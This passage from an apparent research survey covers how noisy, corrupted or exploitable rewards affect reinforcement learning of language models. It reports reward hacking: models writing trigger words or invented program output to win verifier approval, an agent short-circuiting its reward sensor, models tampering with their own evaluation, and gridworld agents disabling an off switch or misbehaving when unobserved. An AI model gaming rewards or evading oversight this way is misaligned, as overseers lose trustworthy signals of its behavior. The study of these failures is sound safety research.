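A developer who knows the error rates might try to compensate by strengthening the signal. El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from each reward and divide by J, which makes the average reward equal to the clean one. This has no effect in ordinary GRPO because the algorithm already rescales rewards, so they also replace the standard deviation it divides by with an estimate of the clean rewards' standard deviation.

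The correction recovers only about a quarter of the performance lost to noisy rewards. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Qwen3-4B trained on competition mathematics with Dr. GRPO scored 24.9% without the correction and 31.6% with it, compared with 52.2% for clean rewards. One likely reason is that dividing by J also magnifies the random part of each update, as it does with Kearns's corrected averages.

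### A KL penalty changes the destination

With a KL penalty, training longer may not help at all. The policy settles where the penalty and the reward balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the initial policy.

The simplest case is a reward that the algorithm does not rescale. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With clean rewards, training therefore multiplies the odds of a right response by exp(1/β). Random errors change the expected reward to 1 − FN for right responses and FP for wrong ones, so the multiplier becomes exp(J/β), where J = 1 − FN − FP.

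With β = 0.2, a strong penalty chosen for illustration, the final share of right responses is:

| Starting share | J = 1 | J = 0.9 | J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 60% | 48% | 11% |

The rare behavior again loses much more, here because it needs a large change in its odds and the penalty discourages large changes. With a weak penalty, the effect nearly disappears. At β = 0.04 and J = 0.5, the multiplier is still about 270,000, which is enough to bring even the 1% behavior above 99.9%. The final result depends on the ratio of J to β.

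GRPO complicates this because its reward scale changes during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes clean GRPO with a KL penalty as a repeated calculation that turns the current success rate into the next one. Training can settle at any rate that the calculation leaves unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues extended this to random errors. They proved that if J is positive, noisy training still ends above its starting point, but below the level that clean training would reach, however long it runs. There may be more than one rate where training can settle, as Mroueh points out for the clean case, so the final rate can also depend on the path that training takes.

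Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own equation. With a penalty, the sharp change at J = 0 becomes gradual. A slightly positive J produces a small improvement and a slightly negative J a limited decline, whereas without the penalty either would slowly lead to an extreme. The penalty thus offers some protection against a verifier that is worse than chance. When the verifier is merely weak, however, the penalty can turn a temporary delay into a permanent loss, so "rate, not fate" no longer holds, because noise then affects the final result as well as the speed of learning.

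### A few errors in the wrong places

Everything so far assumes that errors are random. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how much depends on this assumption. It studies agents that move between states and observe a reward in each. The observed reward is correct in most states but wrong every time in a few. In one example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

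The problem is easy in other respects. The agent can reach every state, stay wherever it likes and explore as long as it wants, and most states have a reasonably high true reward. Even so, two corrupt states can be enough for a nearly worst-case outcome. Suppose that the worst of 100 states looks like the best, and the best looks like the worst. The agent explores all 100, chooses the one that looks best and stays there forever. It earns 0.01 per step when it could have earned 1.

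Only 2% of the states have a wrong reward, but after exploration the agent spends all its time in one of those states. More data does not help, because that state gives the same wrong reward on every visit, whereas a random error would average out. An agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt does no better, because nothing it observes shows which ones.

Everitt and colleagues identify two kinds of structure that avoid this outcome. The first lets the agent check a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot detect a false reading. If it can also learn about that reward from a state known to be reliable, such as a laboratory where people evaluate its behavior carefully, it can find the true reward. It can also find the true reward by majority vote if the number of states providing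 information about it is more than twice the number that can be corrupt. For example, five states are enough if at most two can be corrupt.

The second is to optimize less aggressively. A quantilizing agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the state with the highest. If good states are plentiful and corrupt ones are few, it will probably pick a good one. With 2 corrupt states out of 100, the guaranteed limit on its average loss is about 0.26 per step, compared with 0.99 for an agent that always takes the state with the highest observed reward. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the quantilizing agent's limit is about 0.06. Other kinds of randomness do not offer the same protection. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state if many actions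 lead there.

Unlike these agents, a language model does not try every possible response, so it may never produce the one that a verifier wrongly accepts. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed this case for a simplified model with a single prompt, trained by plain policy gradient, a simpler method than GRPO. They proved that if wrong rewards affect only responses that are very improbable at the start, training stays close to what correct rewards would produce. But the starting probability that this guarantee can tolerate shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run may not be in a long one.

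The analysis also shows that some reward errors help. When rewards can take intermediate values, training can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre response that is much more common than the best one. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward prevents this and can speed up learning. A single error rate doesn't distinguish these helpful errors from harmless or harmful ones.

J has the same weakness when errors depend on the response. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 10% of right responses and always accepts one wrong mode, which initially makes up 1% of wrong responses. The false-positive rate is then 1%, so J starts at 0.89, a value that suggests learning will go well. But the accepted mode earns reward every time, while right responses earn it only 90% of the time. As training removes the other wrong responses, the accepted mode becomes a growing share of those that remain.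 The false-positive rate climbs toward 100% and J falls toward −0.1, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Whether this happens in a given run depends on how common the accepted mode is at the start, how often right responses earn reward and how long training lasts. Rad and colleagues' equation cannot predict this, because it gives every wrong mode the same chance of reward. Shang and colleagues' results cover part of the question, but not for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in the field, so most of what is known about them comes from experiments.

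## Experiments that apply the same noise to different tasks, environments and models

The equations for random errors predict the same threshold, J = 0, for every behavior, but they leave out what a model has learned before noisy training begins. In experiments, that earlier learning can matter as much as the task.

### One noise procedure in three domains

Rahman and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using GRPO to train models from two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama. The Qwen2.5 models came in a general version and a mathematical version, which was trained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text. The Llama models had general instruction training. The problems came from three domains: mathematics, which is common in pretraining data; science (physics, chemistry and biology), which is less common; and graph puzzles, which are rare. For each model, the team kept only problems that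 the model solved in some of 16 attempts but not all.

They then replaced the answer keys for up to 90% of the prompts with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% false keys, most combinations of model and domain scored about as well as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% false keys. Performance degraded starting at 50% false keys for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics and science. Noise tolerance therefore depends on both the model and the task.

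The same share of false keys may also have produced a different J in each domain, because J depends on what share of wrong responses match the false key. At 50% noise, J is 0.375 if a quarter of them match and 0.125 if three quarters do. Puzzles with only a few plausible answers would be closer to the second case, so part of the difference between graph puzzles and mathematics could come from a lower J at the same nominal noise rate. This can't explain why Llama did worse than Qwen in mathematics unless Llama's wrong answers were also more alike than Qwen's.

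### Fast learning as a warning sign

Rahman and colleagues found that noise tolerance went with slow learning. They trained each model on just eight problems with correct keys and recorded when the training reward reached 99% of its maximum, which they call saturation. The table sets these steps beside the results with false keys, which they report by model family:

| Model | Domain | Steps to saturation | With false keys |
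|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | Keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | Keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | Keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | Keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | Degrades from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Science | 61 | Degrades from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55 | Degrades from 50% |

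The order is perfect, but the most fragile Qwen case in science is only 11 steps from the one on graph puzzles, and those two models differ in size and training. The contrast with Llama is much clearer. By the time its reward leveled off, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, while the two Qwen models had gained about 30.

Their explanation is memorization. A model can earn more reward by getting better at solving problems or by learning which answer goes with which problem. If 70% of the keys are false, a model that solves every problem correctly earns reward on only 30% of the prompts, and it can earn more only by learning false answers. Qwen's training reward was lower at higher noise rates. Llama's reward in mathematics followed nearly the same curve at every noise rate, so it fitted false answers about as easily as true ones. A developer therefore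 can't treat a healthy reward curve as evidence that the keys are right.

The small networks that learned modular addition also memorized wrong answers, but they learned the rule too. Llama mostly failed to learn anything that carried over to new problems, possibly because the rule was harder for it to learn than the individual answers.

Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, even after Llama's reward had leveled off. This was evidence against the team's first suspicion, that the failing models explored too little. The team then had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them.

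This measure, called faithfulness, works less well outside mathematics. In science, nearly all models scored high, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama scored similarly. Only a combined measure, the variety among responses with sound reasoning, identified the better model in all three domains. Because the team arrived at it after the simpler measures had failed, it needs to be tested on new models and tasks.

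### Restoring noise tolerance in Llama

A stronger test is to change the model before reinforcement learning and see whether its tolerance changes. Rahman and colleagues did this with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. They gave one copy of the base model another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 43,500 problems, in one version with full reasoning traces and in another with only the final solutions. Reinforcement learning with 70% false keys followed:

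| Preparation | Improvement with 70% false keys |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | None |
| Base model, final solutions | None |
| Base model, reasoning traces | None worth noting |
| Extra mathematical text, final solutions | Modest |
| Extra mathematical text, reasoning traces | Largest |

The model with both kinds of preparation learned at a noise rate where the standard model had not improved at all, so a weakness of the Llama family can't explain the original failure. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are necessary and that extra mathematical pretraining amplifies their effect. That fits their experiments with very little data and with majority votes in place of answer keys. With false keys, however, traces alone did not help, while the extra pretraining alone helped a little. Mathematical pretraining therefore looks more important than reasoning traces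 for learning from noisy keys.

The preparation also raised the share of responses with sound reasoning, as their explanation requires. But it probably made correct answers more common too, and theory predicts that this alone would help under noise. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models with the same initial success rate but different faithfulness.

### How much of the gain needs correct rewards

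Other work on mathematics suggests that some apparent robustness has little to do with learning from noisy signals. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the reward function's outputs while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when trained on clean rewards. By the usual measure, it kept 96% of the gain from clean rewards.

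They also tried a reward that ignored the answer and only checked for phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at over 70%, so at least 65 of the 70 points gained required no information about which answers were right. The model must have had most of the ability already, and training only had to bring it out. At most about five points depended on correct rewards, and the flips removed three of them. These are small differences between few runs, but they show how a large gain from other causes can hide the damage.

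Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made a similar comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer keys were fixed and all wrong. On MATH-500, it scored 9 points below the model trained on clean data. The gap was 10 points on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 on the AMC, an easier competition. A model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did at least as well as the one trained on wrong keys. When the keys were random numbers instead of plausible mistakes, accuracy fell below the untrained model's.

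Zhu and Kang also explain why earlier work found much smaller losses. They reexamined a widely used set of "wrong" answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that eight in a random sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, while in other cases the checking program did not recognize an equivalent form. The researchers had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones, and removed 16.4% of the data. Models trained on the original set had therefore received a fair amount of correct supervision.

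With the cleaned set, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50% noise, five modified algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean keys. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO with the same noise, not even one that used the true noise rate to correct the rewards. Training on wrong keys also shortened the responses. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained only on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

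The training curves fit Rahman and colleagues' account of memorization. When all the keys were wrong, the model earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct keys. The wrong keys were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it could match them with little change.

### Comparing the results on mathematics

Both teams used fixed keys taken from a model's own mistakes, but they reached seemingly opposite conclusions, "destructive" and "robust up to 70%". Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Rahman and colleagues measured whether the model still improved, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of clean training. If clean training adds 30 points on MATH-500, as it did for Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models, a loss of 3 points at 50% noise leaves 90% of the gain. But if only about 9 of those points depend on correct keys, as Zhu and Kang's results suggest,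 the same loss removes a third of the gain from correct keys.

The most dramatic results also come from different noise rates. When 70% of the answer keys are false, 30% of the prompts still reward the right answer, but none do when all the keys are false. The failure of the 100% run is therefore weak evidence about tolerance at 70%.

Correct answers mislabeled as errors may also explain part of the gap. If Rahman and colleagues' false keys contained the same share of correct answers as the older dataset, their 70% would really be about 59%. The share could be even higher, since an answer that the model often gives and the checker rejects may well be a valid alternative. Computer-generated graph puzzles are probably easier to check exactly, so fewer of their false keys may have been correct. That would make the difference between mathematics and graph puzzles smaller than the gap between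 70% and 50%. It would not explain why Llama failed on mathematics at a noise rate that Qwen tolerated.

The teams still disagree about low noise. Rahman and colleagues report results close to clean training with up to 30% false keys, while Zhu and Kang find a measurable loss at 20–30% and conclude that no level is safe. A loss of two or three points would fit both descriptions. Their experiments also differ in model size, number of problems (2,048 and 12,769) and training settings. Repeated runs of one setup at 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% noise, using keys verified to be false, would settle the disagreement.

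Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. Text-to-SQL models translate questions into database queries, and BIRD is a common dataset for training them. They checked 600 BIRD examples by hand and had to correct 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. The largest model also scored lower, so scale and broad pretraining are not enough to make such errors harmless. The losses are similar to those in mathematics, but the two experiments differ too much to rank the tasks.

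### Errors that change from one pass to the next

Programming looks more robust than either task in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and flipped the test results of entire groups of responses. The untrained model scored 0.487. The last column gives the share of the clean gain that each noise rate left:

| Groups flipped | Best score | Share of clean gain |
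|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.896 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.880 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.817 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.599 | 27% |

This noise was much easier to learn from than a false answer key. The program drew new errors each time a problem came up, and the model saw each problem roughly 33 times in about 260 steps. With 30% flips, fewer than 1% of the problems would have had wrong signals on most of those occasions, whereas with 30% false keys, 30% of the problems have a wrong signal every time. Much of the noise from flips should therefore cancel, although this is not a simple majority vote because the model changes between passes. A deployed verifier usually repeats its mistakes when it sees the same response, so the table is a poor guide to how much error training can tolerate from such a verifier.

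At 50% flips J is zero, yet the model still improved because the noise did not affect a second reward. Responses without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of 0.25 at every noise rate. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before producing any code, so learning to finish and format them could raise the score considerably. The same run therefore trained formatting with a clean signal and correctness with a useless one. The remaining 27% probably reflects formatting, though the researchers could not fully separate the two.

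A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same sensitivity to how errors are grouped. With 10% noise, its best score was 0.900 when whole groups were wrong and 0.866 (from a single run) when individual responses were wrong, compared with 0.905 for clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B was little use for measuring noise tolerance because, even with clean rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505, a much larger drop than any effect of 10% noise.

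The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. This resembles an exploitable error, a possibility that controlled experiments on the structure of errors can test more directly.

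### More computation and other training objectives

If random errors only slow learning, as Rad and colleagues predicted, more computation should make up for a poor verifier. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on grade-school mathematics with two Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing computation by sampling more responses per prompt brought quickly diminishing returns, and the models still performed worse than with clean training.

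The result is evidence against using larger groups to offset noise, but it only partly tests the prediction. Larger groups make each update less random, whereas the theory suggests training for more steps. A direct test would continue the noisy runs until their scores stopped rising.

False negatives also lowered accuracy faster than false positives in this experiment, whereas Rad and colleagues saw the reverse on Python problems at J = 0.3. The two results can both be right, because which error does more damage depends on how common right responses are. Rad and colleagues' model was seldom right at the start, while models trained on grade-school problems often become right most of the time. (Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but with errors shared across a group, swapping the rates produces almost exactly the same training signal, so their results can't show which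 is worse.)

The training objective can matter more than the task. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, trained a small Qwen model on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. They gave 20% of the training questions an answer taken from another question. Their method multiplies the ordinary reinforcement learning update by 1/P^q, where P is the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer, so a higher q gives more weight to unlikely answers. For an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the factor is 10,000 at q = 1 and 1,000 at q = 0.75.

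| Setting | Accuracy, clean answers | Accuracy, 20% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 21.9% | 15.6% |
| q = 0.75 | 30.5% | 29.6% |

With the same task, model and wrong answers, one setting lost 6.3 points and the other lost 0.9. Three of the four figures come from single runs. A high q gives a large boost to unlikely answers, which usually include wrong answers borrowed from other questions but also include right answers that the model rarely finds. With q at 0.5 or below, this model learned nothing from clean data, and a larger Qwen model learned nothing even at 0.75. A developer who lowers q to protect a common behavior from errors may therefore prevent the model from learning a rare one.

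### False alarms in simple safety environments

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) compares several safety behaviors under the same noise. The experiments use gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent sees a reward for completing its task but not its safety score, and it learns about safety only from a warning after each dangerous step.

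The agent in these experiments is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that plans its moves according to a short list of written rules. In each of three rounds, it makes three attempts, reads the record, including the warnings, and rewrites the rules. Its weights don't change. The results therefore show how well a model reasons about unreliable evidence, which may differ greatly from how training on the same evidence would change it. The model also had information that warnings might be noisy, while an ordinary reward algorithm treats every signal as valid.

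Gallego added false alarms to between 5% and 50% of the safe steps and left all true warnings in place. A false alarm penalizes a correct action, so it is a false negative in terms of rewards. At the highest rate, J is still 0.5. The table shows the lowest safety score across the noise rates, as a share of the score with accurate warnings. The last column, calculated from Gallego's scores for each route, shows what an agent would get by always behaving unsafely.

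| Environment | Unsafe behavior | Lowest share kept | Share for unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch | Disabling a switch that can stop the agent | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Whisky and Gold | Taking an item that makes its moves random | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden square when unobserved | 0.41 | 0.41 |
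| Boat Race | Circling the track in the wrong direction | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In Off Switch, the score did not fall even at 50% false alarms, while in Absent Supervisor it fell by 59% once false alarms reached 20%. The last two columns match in every environment where the score fell, so the agent had gone back to fully unsafe behavior there. This includes Side Effects, where Gallego describes the 19% loss as graceful degradation. The percentages differ because the penalties differ. The agent lost its safe behavior at 10% false alarms in Side Effects and at 20% in Absent Supervisor, so by this measure the behavior was more fragile in Side Effects.

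According to Gallego, Off Switch was robust because pressing a button is easy to tell apart from ordinary movement. But the warnings alone could hardly have been enough to single out the button. Of the 12 steps on the unsafe route, 11 are harmless. With 50% false alarms, each harmless step has a one-in-eight chance of triggering an alarm in all three attempts, so on average one or two would look just as dangerous as the button. The agent probably relied on what it already knew about which objects are likely to matter. In Whisky and Gold, agents that saw only the reward also learned to avoid the item, so the warnings were not needed.

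The result for Absent Supervisor is less certain than the 59% figure makes it seem. In the main experiment, three runs with accurate warnings scored between 17 and 41, with a median of 25. The noise experiment uses 41, the top of that range, as its clean baseline, and its lowest score, 17, equals the bottom of the range. Noise may well have made failure more likely, but a single failure at each noise rate would not prove it.

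The oddest pattern is in Boat Race, where the agent went the wrong way at 5% false alarms but behaved safely at 10% and above. Gallego suggests that the agent treats a few false alarms as meaningful evidence but treats many as suspect. One of the rules written at higher noise rates offers some support, since it told the agent to ignore a warning unless it occurred at least twice for the same action in the same place. Three attempts of 20 steps would produce about 3 false alarms at 5% and 30 at 50%, so the agent could plausibly treat the two cases differently.

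So far, chance explains the dip equally well. The agent in Boat Race goes the right way by default, but it also strayed in some runs without false alarms, both when it received one warning per attempt instead of one per step and when Gallego used Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. Many more runs at 5% and 10% would show whether the dip is real. The experiments also don't test missed warnings, which Gallego expects to be worse than false alarms because a missing signal gives the agent nothing to question.

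### Situations that separate the intended goal from a lookalike

In Absent Supervisor, a behavior could be fragile for another reason. When the supervisor is present, an agent that always avoids the forbidden square acts the same as one that avoids it only when observed. The two differ only in the half of attempts when the supervisor is absent. Each round has three attempts, so there are only one or two in which a warning can teach the agent to avoid the square always, rather than only when observed.

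In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. The classic example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Every reward in training had been correct, but the training levels contained no evidence about whether the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin or the end of the level. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the failure.

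Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many "distinguishing" levels training needs, meaning levels where an agent that does its best at the lookalike goal can do badly at the intended one. In one of their environments, a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that just runs to that corner fails only in levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

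Their first theorem explains why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training and the reward in every level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the lookalike goal perfectly then loses at most α in average reward. Training never finds the exact optimum, so if it stops within ε of the best possible score and α is no larger than ε, the agent can end up with the wrong goal. With 1% distinguishing levels, for example, the mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 in average reward.

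In the experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to teach the intended goal when the cheese was usually in the corner. It needed about the same share in a task with keys and chests, where the lookalike goal was to collect more keys than necessary. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. The amount of evidence needed varied tenfold between similar environments, even with correct rewards.

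They also tested methods that look for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than it could, and train on those levels more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so these methods increase the share of distinguishing levels. All of them succeeded in the corner task when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task.

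Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels and did not test errors there. Errors in these levels should do more harm than errors elsewhere, but this is an inference. Suppose 12 of every 100 levels are distinguishing and the agent needs about 10 to learn the intended goal. If one of the 12 rewards the lookalike goal instead, it roughly cancels one of the other 11 and leaves a net 10, which is just enough. That one error is a noise rate of 1% over all levels, and it uses up the entire margin. An error in a randomly chosen level would affect a distinguishing level only about one time in eight.

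Errors are also likely to be concentrated in the levels where the cheese is not in the corner. Suppose an evaluator doesn't check where the cheese is and rewards the mouse whenever it reaches the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 2% of the levels, the evaluator is right in the other 98%, and a random check of 50 levels would find one error on average. But only those 2% could teach the mouse to look for the cheese, and in all of them the evaluator would reward it for going to the corner instead.

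Methods that prioritize high-regret levels could make this worse. Under the evaluator's rewards, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has high regret in exactly those 2% of levels, so the method would select them more often and train away the correct behavior. Before giving rare situations more weight, a developer would need to check their labels separately, because the average error rate over the whole dataset is almost no guide to the accuracy of those labels.

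## Experiments that vary the structure of the error at a given rate

An average error rate is also a poor guide when training can make a rare error common. Egashira and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the errors and keeping the task and models the same.

### One arithmetic task, many kinds of error

The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with three to six terms. A program generated new problems for every training step, so the models could not memorize answers. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, both without instruction training. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, writing four responses per problem. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt on new problems:

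| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
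| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm to Qwen. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of such errors as a delay, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. A longer run might have closed that gap.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started near 100% and J near zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to repeat words so that the language detector misclassified its answers, and both then improved at arithmetic. But a model can't avoid the errors if the verifier rejects everything in one subject, so training on that subject provides no useful signal.

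Systematic false positives were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned reward, so the advantages within most groups were zero and learning stopped. Accuracy stayed where it was, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

They also cut a tolerance range in half, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, yet the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Their explanation is that a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides roughly balance.

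### Why one word stalls learning and another destroys it

The verifier treated "Certainly" and "python" identically, but models learned different behavior from each. Models trained with "Certainly" as the trigger wrote "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum as usual. Models trained with "python" wrote something like a Python program, which they could not run, and then made up its output.

The damage also differed in kind. With 16 attempts per problem, the "Certainly" version of Qwen solved 90% of problems, almost the same as after clean training (91%), so it could still do the arithmetic but did it less consistently. The "python" version solved 4%, compared with 86% before any training.

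To measure how well a habit fits the task, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They score the responses with a perfect verifier, compute each response's advantage within its group, and average over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all responses y that contain t

For example, if one response in a group of four is right, it has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right response and one wrong response has an average advantage of +0.58 in this group. If it appears only in wrong responses, its average advantage is −0.58.

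They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They had measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage in the untrained model's responses. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
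| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse; with "reason step by", the model just repeated the prompt. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage did no harm, because training on right answers made it disappear before the false rewards could make it common. Phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau even when they were rare, because they spread along with the right answers.

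The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the damage follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. The product is largest for "to the result", which did far less damage than "reason step by". The sign of the conditional advantage indicates what kind of failure to expect, and when the sign is negative, frequency determines whether that failure occurs. Even the rarer phrases appeared in at least 5% of responses, so the experiment can't show what happens to a trigger that appears once in 10,000.

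The same error can affect another model differently. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which only stalled the two base models, made this one collapse at all but the smallest tolerance. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not encourage improvement.

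Errors can also interact. When the verifier accepted "Certainly" and also rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing the trigger and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination, although neither error alone had that effect.

The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. These results all come from one type of arithmetic problem, with errors that the researchers designed.

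### How often the error has to pay

In the experiments so far, the verifier accepted every wrong response that contained the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted only some of these responses. With "python", accuracy collapsed when the verifier accepted 100% of them. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fail completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100, but it remained below the clean level. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. With "Certainly" and the near misses, by contrast, results improved gradually as the acceptance rate fell.

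Differences in average reward would explain both patterns, though the paper does not make this comparison. A made-up program output is almost always wrong, so it earns reward about as often as the verifier accepts the trigger. Doing the sum earns reward as often as the model gets it right, which clean training raises to 86% for Qwen and 94% for OLMo. The trigger therefore earns more reward than doing the sum at 100% reliability, but in the long run it earns less at 80% and much less at 50%.

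At the initial accuracy of about 20%, even the trigger with 50% reliability earns more reward than doing the arithmetic. The outcome then depends on whether the model improves at arithmetic before the trigger takes over. Qwen could probably exceed 50% accuracy quickly, because sampling less randomly was enough to raise the untrained model's accuracy to 53%. At 80% reliability, it needed to reach a higher accuracy, which fits its early decline.

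A response can contain "Certainly" and also do the sum, so the two do not compete. Once every response contains the word, right answers always earn reward and wrong ones earn it with probability r, the trigger's reliability. J is then 1 − r, which is zero at 100% reliability, 0.2 at 80% and 0.5 at 50%. More of the true signal remains as reliability falls, so the improvement is gradual.

If this explanation is right, the same error could be nearly harmless for one behavior and ruinous for another. A shortcut that is rewarded half the time earns less than a behavior the model can learn to perform 90% of the time, but more than one it can learn to perform only 40% of the time. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, because they did not vary the difficulty of the task. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey is consistent with it. The models in that study tried to tamper with their own evaluation,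 failed and gave up, then tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

### Natural errors that models did not exploit

The errors in deployed test suites are systematic too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang tested whether models learn to exploit these errors. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard collection. In one condition, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other from a separate set of about 105 per task. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps, without a KL penalty. Before training, 15.3% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

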